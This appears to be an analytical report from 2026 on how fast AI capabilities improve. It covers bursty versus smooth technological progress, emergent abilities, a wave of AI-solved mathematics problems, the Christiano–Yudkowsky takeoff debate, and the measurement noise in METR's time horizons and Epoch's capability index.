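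A single famous record proves little about technology in general. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis ran a broader test by tracing the performance of 14 technologies in four markets. Most showed long periods without improvement followed by sharp jumps, rather than the single S-curve of the standard account. Some rival technologies overtook each other several times and others never did, whereas the standard account has the newer one start lower and cross the older one once.

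In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues turned this finding into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. It separately predicts the size of the next improvement and how long it will take to arrive. They tested it on 25 technologies, from car batteries to computer printers, by using the earlier years of each record to predict the last five. Step And Wait predicted those years better than exponential curves and S-curves did.

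This supports the idea that progress comes in bursts, with two reservations. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year, so some flat years reflect production problems, regulation or agreements between competitors rather than a pause in research. They also followed each technology separately, and lighting as a whole can keep improving while one kind of lamp goes ten years without improvement, if another kind overtakes it.

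Their results also suggest that waiting times aren't completely arbitrary. Technologies that had already taken many steps tended to take smaller ones, with shorter waits between them. AI, which now has a new leading model every few weeks, looks like an extreme case of this. But as more technologies competed in a market, steps got smaller and waits got longer, perhaps because the technologies had to share the available money and researchers. If AI researchers abandoned today's approach for half a dozen rivals, progress on each might be slow for the same reason.

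### A few big innovations or many small ones?

The smooth trend in AI software comes mainly from one estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) drew on more than 200 evaluations and found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved every eight or nine months since 2012. That amounts to a 22,000-fold gain by 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, the network design introduced in 2017, and undid its later refinements one by one. Most had saved less than half the computing, and all of them together fell far short of 22,000-fold. So they compared transformers of various sizes with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level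 of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated that an LSTM would need 352 times as much computing as an early transformer.

Developers gained another 3.7-fold improvement from the "Chinchilla" result of 2022, which showed that their models had been too large for the amount of text used to train them. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, and the transformer and Chinchilla together account for 88%. The researchers conclude that progress is less steady than a smooth exponential suggests, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design.

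The exact percentages are uncertain. The reconstruction accounts for a factor of 3,360 and leaves a further factor of 6.5 unexplained. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. Still, the two innovations keep a majority share when the researchers vary the key scaling estimate by 25% in either direction. The number of innovations also depends on how one counts the transformer, since attention, its central mechanism, had been used in machine translation since 2014.

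The trend still looked smooth because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, and training budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year. One invention from 2017 therefore kept producing gains in measured efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a developer who trained the same modern design with more and more computing power, without inventing anything, would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM but nothing relative to an ordinary transformer.

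So a few big inventions are enough to produce a smooth trend if budgets grow regularly, but the trend is then only as dependable as that growth. If limits on computing power stopped training runs from growing, these gains would stop too.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) makes a better case for many small contributions. Patel and Han combined each year's publicly known training recipe with each year's best public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. They found little interaction between the two, so the gains plausibly multiply, which would make about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The data gains came from larger scrapes of the web and better ways to extract and filter text, rather than from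 any single breakthrough.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Patel and Han started in 2019, when the transformer was already standard, so their results could not include its contribution. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 and left data out of their total. Together, the studies suggest one very large design change, followed by years of smaller gains in models built on it. Patel and Han warn that filtering data probably matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb lower-quality text.

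Reinforcement learning seems to work the same way. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* argues that recent models have improved mainly because developers pay experts to produce training material for one skill after another, with hundreds of people working on each. Thousands of such additions would average out to steady progress, but they all rely on the same training method. If that method stopped working well, having more datasets would help little.

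### Will the next method come in time?

Some researchers think AI needs a method that nobody has found yet. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says the field has now returned to an age of research. *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, by Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, quotes OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman betting that a new design will be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. Marcus takes this as a sign that insiders are losing faith in scaling. Altman's remark doesn't imply that, since he could expect a better design and still think the current one can improve a lot.

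Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that the need for a new method would hardly delay AI. Part of the argument relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so by this rule the median wait for an equally important method is nine more years. Alexander puts the chance that one arrives within three years at 25%. He gives the same chance that something as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, arrives within five years.

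The essay reports only the short waits, but the distribution has a long tail. The formula that gives a 25% chance of waiting less than three years also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, there is a 25% chance of waiting more than 48 years. The rule is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that a new method is decades away, and equally anyone who is sure that it's close.

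Alexander also argues that the number of researchers usually rises enough to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that in AI this time may even shrink. The essay's list of landmarks has gaps of 43, 7, 5 and 2 years between 1967 and 2024. The shrinking gaps could mean that discoveries are speeding up, or that recent events look bigger now than they will in hindsight. For example, the 2022 landmark is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned language models into chatbots, but a list drawn up in 2050 might leave it out.

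The essay's stronger argument is that labs have little reason to risk an untested method while the current one still turns computing into better results. Alexander expects that if scaling stopped working, there would be "a few months of confusion" while labs tried the proposals they already had, and then scaling would resume. The new method would also spread quickly, because the chips and data centres now exist. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT mostly because developers had to scale up. On this view, new methods don't arrive at random, because a stall draws research effort towards the next one.

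That is the best reason to expect short plateaus. It also answers the common objection that smooth forecasts depend on new methods turning up at the right moment by luck. But there is little evidence for it. In the shift from pretraining to reasoning, 18 months separated GPT-4 from o1-preview, although researchers had known since 2022 that models answer better when they write out their steps. Models kept improving in the meantime, so progress didn't fully stall, but the gap was still much longer than a few months.

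Readers who replied on Astral Codex Ten raised continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release, as a harder test case. One cited Steven Byrnes's argument that a system trained by imitation can't be turned into a continual learner, and added that nobody can predict how long it will take to get past this. Another thought the obstacle was mostly economic. Labs replace their models every couple of months, so a company whose copy had learned on the job would have to start over with each upgrade. On this view, continual learning would become a much more attractive target if scaling ran out. The two readers disagree about whether the missing method is difficult or merely neglected, and a sudden increase in research effort can be relied on to produce it only if it has merely been neglected.

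In a different reply, the writer urged forecasters to be humbler, to compare AI with the many technologies that failed to arrive on schedule, and to explain why they couldn't have the same blind spots. This objection applies to Alexander's argument because it assumes that the right proposal already exists. Even if it does, labs may struggle to recognise it, because small tests can miss techniques that help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of these techniques might even make small models worse. A lab choosing among ten such proposals would have to try several in large, expensive training runs, and the length of the plateau would depend on how many runs it could afford at once.

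## Why do some abilities arrive suddenly while broad measures climb steadily?

A late method is only one source of unevenness. Even when AI improves at a constant rate, a particular ability can be absent for years and then appear within months. Mathematics is the clearest case, with a leap that no broad index matched. In mid-2024 AI systems struggled with high-school problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

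### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has to get every one right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will finish the task about 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 95% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. A test of single steps would show a modest improvement, but for someone who needs the whole task done, the model has gone from nearly useless to useful.

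In the next table, the error rate per step halves from each row to the next, which stands for steady underlying progress.

| Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | almost none |
| 20% | 11% | almost none |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 0.6% | 94% | 53% |

Success on the 100-step task stays near zero until the 10-step task is mostly solved. The error rate per step must halve a little over three more times for a task ten times as long to reach the same success rate. The length of task that a model completes half the time, in steps, is roughly 0.7 divided by that error rate, so it doubles whenever the error rate halves. This is one way that the time horizon could double smoothly even though success on each task rises abruptly. An index that combines many tests rises smoothly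 for a similar reason, since scores on some tests are starting to rise while others are close to 100%.

Real mistakes aren't independent, and models can sometimes catch them. If a model that gets each step right 80% of the time could detect every failed step and retry it once, its reliability per step would rise to 96%, and it would finish the ten-step task 66% of the time. This one new skill would produce a real jump without any other improvement. Mathematics is unusually well suited to catching mistakes because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean.

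The pace of progress also depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. AI systems will solve a hundred problems at about the same time if they all require similar ability, but over a long period if they range from easy to nearly impossible.

### Were "emergent abilities" a mirage?

Researchers argued about such thresholds in language models well before the mathematical results. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored near zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

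Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the scoring. If a sum with one wrong digit earns no credit, arithmetic becomes a many-step task like those in the table. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the same family of models improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, including exact match. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough score. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains.

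The reply was right about the scoring, but its title overstates the case. Partial credit helps a forecaster see progress that all-or-nothing scoring hides, but an accountant still can't use a total with seven of its eight digits right. When only complete success has any value, the threshold is part of the task as well as the scoring. Proofs are mostly like this, although a failed proof can contain useful ideas.

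Some thresholds also remain when the scoring changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and compared them by pretraining loss. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under scores that give partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. From these, they could sometimes predict when it would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much compute. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so this gives roughly a year's notice, but only for tasks that someone has already thought to test.

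### The mathematical wave of 2026

Google DeepMind's systems came within a point of gold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, according to SBS's *160년 난제 리만 가설마저 풀어낸 AI…인간 수학자는 번역가로 전락할까* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold in 2025. Early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that he still thought contest gold was a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve. That May, an OpenAI model settled a fairly famous research question, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. By August, many mathematicians were calling the change a phase transition, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came exactly six months after the Erdős announcement, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

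*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the best count of the wave. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and checks when each was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. That is an annualized rate of 64, sixteen times the previous single-year record of four.

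Ranking by mentions favours famous problems, which are the ones AI companies most want to solve. But the effect is also large in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by having language models compare pairs and judge which is more important. A single OpenAI release on 6 October included results on 90 of those 500, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

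Finding counterexamples doesn't explain most of AI's recent results in mathematics. Only 21% of the problems in OpenAI's October release fell to counterexamples, by Leech and colleagues' count. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Some mathematicians had suspected that AI was good mainly at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through many candidates. After Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July, Andrew Blumberg reasonably called that result exactly the sort of thing AI should be able to do, as quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*.

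Epoch's general index, meanwhile, had been rising by about 14 points a year, or about seven points every six months. The best models that autumn scored above that trend, but the index showed nothing like a sixteenfold jump.

Sudden arrivals and a steady climb are compatible. The invented benchmark in the first table of this report had a slope of 4, and capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Under the logistic formula, the odds of solving a problem therefore multiply by nine every year. Suppose a developer tries 4,000 open problems each year, starting with a success rate of 0.01%.

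| Year | Success rate | Problems solved out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0.09% | 4 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 32 |
| 3 | 7% | about 270 |
| 4 | 40% | about 1,600 |

For two years hardly anything happens, and in the third the results pour in, although capability has risen by the same amount every year.

Actual solve rates are roughly compatible with this. In spring 2026 Google DeepMind's best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 2.5%, according to a passage on the link site Backlist. In October OpenAI reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, but it fully solved only 63% of those, or 6% of the total. The odds of success therefore rose between two- and fourfold in about half a year, and ninefold annual growth would raise them threefold in that time. The match is partly luck, because the two sets of problems differ and the slope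 of 4 is made up. Still, this many new results could appear without AI progress itself speeding up.

Attention and timing made the rise in results steeper. Few people had tried AI on open problems before late 2025, which partly explains the low earlier counts. OpenAI also published several weeks of results on one day. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing, so cost was no longer much of an obstacle.

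About 800 of the 1,221 Erdős problems were still unsolved on 19 November. By then, SBS reports, people had solved 340 without AI, and AI had solved or helped to solve another 72, including 18 it solved alone. If the remaining problems are only slightly too hard for current models, the next improvement will lead to hundreds more solutions, but if many of them need a kind of thinking that today's models lack, solutions will become less frequent. OpenAI could help to distinguish these cases by publishing its failures, but it has not said which of the 4,000 problems its system failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

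Knowing that some abilities arrive suddenly at a threshold does not tell anyone where that threshold is. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature, with "thousands of conjectures suddenly being solved". Yet he guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come around 2050.

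### Forecasting what AI cannot do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an Epoch AI essay, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works best for tasks AI can already do with at least minimal competence. For tasks it can't do at all, there is almost no past performance to extrapolate from.

A score of zero gives little basis for predicting when an ability will arrive. If a model fails all 100 problems on a test, its true success rate is probably below 3%, but it could be 2% or 0.002%. If the odds of success grow ninefold a year, a model would take about three years to get from the lower rate to the higher one, and it could score zero the whole time. A straight line fitted to those scores would predict only more zeros, even though the true rate was rising.

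Erdil collects examples of people who assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne tied automation to tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules, and deep learning soon removed that requirement. Later in the decade other economists described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, shortly before it began to write and draw. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that included neither programming nor mathematics. More recently Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. That estimate starts from the share of tasks already exposed to language models, so it leaves out any ability that arrives later. All of these examples underestimate AI, but a fuller list would include overestimates, such as the driverless cars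 that companies promised for 2020.

Erdil instead starts from the human brain, a physical system that does these tasks with limited resources. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, so learning until the age of thirty takes about 10^24 operations. AI developers already have that much computing power, and enough data for most tasks, so what they lack is an algorithm as good as the brain's.

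Thermodynamic limits imply that evolution used at most about 10^45 operations to find that algorithm. Developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 by early 2025. Erdil treats each power of ten from there to 10^45 as equally likely to be the amount needed, and expects cumulative computing to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10^30, that growth covers three of the remaining fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding a good enough algorithm. Halving that to allow for errors in the model leaves 10%, which Erdil considers too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

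The result depends heavily on the upper bound. If the search needed at most 10^36 operations, the same three powers of ten would give a 50% chance. So the method can show that a sudden arrival is plausible, but not when it will happen. It is better at ranking tasks by how hard they are to automate. Human sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while evolution has had almost no time to shape our ability to do abstract science, so Erdil expected scientific reasoning to be among the easier things to automate. Many economists had expected the reverse, but progress in mathematics in 2026 has fit Erdil's prediction.

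### Christiano and Yudkowsky on continuity

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2021 debate between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether transformative AI would arrive gradually or abruptly. Christiano argued for the gradual view and predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though he put the chance of the abrupt alternative at about a third. He reasoned that anyone who can build an impressive machine could have built a slightly worse but still valuable one a little earlier.

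Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is human evolution. The number of neurons increased about fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, and that an ability nobody is trying to improve can jump when someone starts trying or when it improves by accident. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects them to pick up easy gains in usefulness as they go. Yudkowsky replies that general ability may have a threshold even when a developer is aiming for it.

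They also disagreed about what a smooth curve proves. Yudkowsky accepts that someone may later find a measure that rose steadily all along, but objects that nobody knows in advance which point on that curve brings which ability. In the same debate, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that you can't tell from a model's score on a text-prediction test that it will be useful when a slightly worse model is a toy. Christiano thought this criticism unfair and offered to predict gradual change in any measure Yudkowsky chose, including jobs and revenue.

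The mathematical wave partly supports each of them. Christiano can point to the many precursors, from high-school exercises through contest medals and minor Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis. But the whole climb took less than two and a half years, and the number of famous problems solved, the measure mathematicians noticed, shot up while the index did not. Christiano could say that his argument allows a jump there because AI companies weren't aiming at open problems until recently. That is fair, but it makes his argument less reassuring, because companies aren't yet aiming at many other things, and those could jump too.

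The wave has hardly shown up in world output, the measure Christiano chose. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects applications once people understand the ideas behind them.

The two men did agree on one bet. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached gold in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky gave this result about twice the probability, it should move an undecided reader from even odds to about two to one in his favour. Even that shift is generous to him, because someone can expect fast progress in mathematics without expecting a sudden leap to superintelligence.

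### How often technology jumps

Historical examples tend not to settle this debate because each side has its own. Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons, and Christiano cites ships and chess programs. The research group AI Impacts tried to be more systematic by counting sudden jumps across 37 technological trends. In a study reported in 2020, Katja Grace and colleagues measured each new record by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represented, and counted jumps of at least ten years as substantial. They found ten events that each represented more than a century of progress and rested on solid data, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

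The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the enormous steamship Great Eastern and a ceramic that superconducts at much higher temperatures than earlier materials. The researchers looked for trends where they expected jumps, so large jumps are rarer than ten cases in 37 trends might suggest.

Whether nuclear weapons were a sudden advance depends on the measure. In 1945, the energy released per kilogram of explosive jumped by the equivalent of thousands of years of earlier progress. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, since the first bombs were extremely expensive. This supports Christiano's view that progress is smoother in the qualities buyers pay for, although the bomb's effects on Hiroshima were still sudden and devastating.

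The same measure can be applied to mathematics. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would need about 56 years to resolve 32 problems out of 100. djbinder's comparison with the period from 1992 to 2025 gives a lower figure of at least 34 years. Either figure would exceed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold but fall short of a century. The comparison is loose, because AI Impacts scored single inventions and the 32 solutions came from several systems over six months. Progress over those months was very fast but came in visible steps, and anyone who had waited for the first famous problem to be solved before preparing would have had half a year before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved.

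## How fast has AI improved, and has the pace changed?

The number of solved problems depends on which ones people choose to attempt, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI improves in general. METR's time horizon and Epoch's index give a better record, because both compare many models over several years using a fixed method. On both measures, progress since about 2024 has been roughly twice as fast as before. It is much less clear whether progress sped up again in 2026.

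### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts with tasks that people and AI models can attempt under the same conditions. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each comes with a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian say that about four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

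METR then runs each model six times on every task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. A better model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero.

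Suppose β is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Doubling the length of a task then halves the odds of success, which equal the model's time horizon divided by the length of the task. A model with a 16-hour horizon would have odds of 4 to 1 on a 4-hour task, or an 80% chance, and odds of 1 to 4 on a 64-hour task, or a 20% chance.

The last step is to plot each model's time horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fit a straight line through the leading models. The slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps do not use release dates, so the method does not force the growth to be exponential. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on the models released up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse.

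A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. METR wants long tasks to be ones that can't easily be split into independent pieces, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new fault, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

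### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch's index has to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Each benchmark is informative for only a few years, so the index links old benchmarks to new ones through the models tested on both. It uses Ho and colleagues' formula, in which a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 1. On an old benchmark, model A scores 20% and model B scores 50%. On a newer one, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%. The formula puts B 1.4 units above A, and C 2.2 units above B. C is therefore 3.6 units above A, although the two have no test in common. Real scores never fit the formula this neatly, so Epoch looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing all the scores together. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores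 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

This makes the index broader than METR's measure, and Epoch doesn't have to pay people to do timed tasks. But a point on the index has no meaning outside it, whereas everyone knows what an hour of work is. Naam's Substack essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) gives a rule of thumb for converting between the two measures. Among the models METR had tested, about five points on the index went with one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success.

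### The record up to November 2026

METR published its first trend in March 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and said the trend might have accelerated.

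In January 2026, METR replaced its test suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which had more long tasks. On the new suite, the time horizon doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old tasks (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

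| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference over a few years. Three years at the first rate would multiply the time horizon by about 35, and three years at the last rate by about 1,000.

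Epoch's index has been steadier. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best, and Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. By Naam's rule of thumb, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings of the time horizon, or one every 130 days. That almost exactly matches METR's January figure, but the match is weak confirmation because the rule comes from the models METR tested.

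### How noisy is one reading?

METR's central estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range. At 131 days per doubling, AI would take about 16 months to go from the bottom of that range to the top.

The interval is so wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. The 50% point is easiest to find with tasks that the model fails about half the time, and only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Suppose a model passes 60% of 31 eight-hour tasks. Because of chance alone, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 77%. If each doubling in task length halves the odds of success, its time horizon could be anywhere from 6 to 27 hours. METR's tasks gave less information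 than this example suggests, because many belong to families of similar tasks that a model tends to pass or fail together.

A shortage of suitable tasks also affected earlier readings. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks, in the one-to-four-hour range, determined how people saw AI progress in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise a model's score, perhaps unintentionally, by training it on similar material.

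When a model passes nearly every task, its estimated time horizon also depends more on the statistical method. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. This lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and those for older models by less, according to its note on modelling choices (METR, 2026).

Estimates of the doubling time are much more robust than estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's timings are all twice as long as they should be, every model's time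 horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, though the public data can't test this. If so, those people would have finished faster than an ordinary professional, making the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

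### A steeper slope since 2024

On a logarithmic chart, a steeper trend, a one-time jump and a measurement that is high by chance look alike at first. If the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.5, then after 7 months the time horizon would be twice what the old trend predicted, after 14 months four times, and after 28 months 16 times. After a one-time doubling, it would stay at twice the old trend. If the measurement was high by chance, later models would fall back to the old trend.

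*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post, argues that growth sped up in 2024, from about threefold a year to about tenfold. It says that Epoch's index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

Later measurements support the argument. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time would give a time horizon of about 7 hours in November 2026. METR's estimate of a 131-day doubling time would give about 25 hours, and METR measured up to 27. The match is partly luck, because the November tasks were different. But the gap between the measured horizons and the seven-month trend kept widening for almost three years, which is hard to explain as one jump or a few lucky measurements.

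Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. Changing the task suite cut the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days, although the two estimates also used slightly different sets of models. The older, slower trend relies on very few models, and METR carried that trend's first three data points over from the old suite.

The best models' time horizons could have risen quickly between 2023 and early 2025 without much improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and the best models went through that range in this period. But if this were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed once models got past 30 minutes. Instead, time horizons rose from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months.

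The blog post predicted that the fast pace would be temporary and that slower progress would return in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of spending on computing, so developers could increase it much faster than their budgets. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can multiply it by ten twice before it uses up the whole budget. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but there is still another year for the prediction to come true.

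### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations in April 2026. METR added it to the chart in May with a time horizon of about 16 hours, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the chart.

Mythos's jump on METR's chart is smaller than the reaction suggested. Opus 4.6 had come out about two months earlier with a time horizon of 12 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, two months of progress would raise it to between 16 and 17 hours. Starting instead from a time horizon of one hour in March 2025, the same trend predicts about 8 hours, so Mythos was at twice the expected level. A factor of two could easily be noise, given how wide the interval for Opus 4.6 was.

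But METR's tasks would not have revealed a much bigger jump either, because a model that could do 60-hour tasks would also have passed nearly all of them. The reading is therefore weak evidence that Mythos was on trend, and no evidence that it was only slightly above trend.

Epoch's index is more useful here because it draws on harder tests from many fields. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cites a graph by Naam in which Mythos is not far off the index's trend. If the graph is right, Mythos may have been a large advance in some kinds of software work and an ordinary one elsewhere.

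Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the answer depends on whether unreleased models are counted. He grants that, from public models alone, one could argue there was a one-time jump at Mythos without a lasting change in the rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule that out because progress continued at the faster rate. The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

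One company's rate of improvement can also differ from the whole field's. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. If a lab starts six points behind and catches up in a year when the frontier rises by 14, its own score rises by 20, even though the frontier moved no faster than usual. Catching up can't explain gains Anthropic made after it took the lead, so the argument depends on how its internal models compare with those of other labs, and nobody has published that comparison.

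Public data can't yet show whether Mythos was a one-time jump or the start of faster growth. Even if the doubling time had halved in April, from 131 days, the time horizon by November would be only about three times as long as the old trend predicted. A one-time tripling in April would produce the same gap.

### Half the time, on software tasks

Marcus mainly objects that METR's headline figure counts a model as able to do a task it fails half the time. Mythos may have solved nearly all of METR's tasks at that standard, but it would have plenty of room for improvement if METR required an 80% or 95% success rate. Marcus also points out that the tasks are about software, so a model with a 16-hour time horizon can't necessarily do most things that people do in 16 hours, or even watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

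The first point matters a lot to anyone who wants to rely on a model. By the odds rule above, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success becomes 4 hours at 80%, about 50 minutes at 95% and about 10 minutes at 99%. Naam gives 4 hours as METR's 80% figure for Mythos, so the rule is about right at that level. The last two figures are guesses, because METR doesn't publish horizons at such high success rates. METR says that measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

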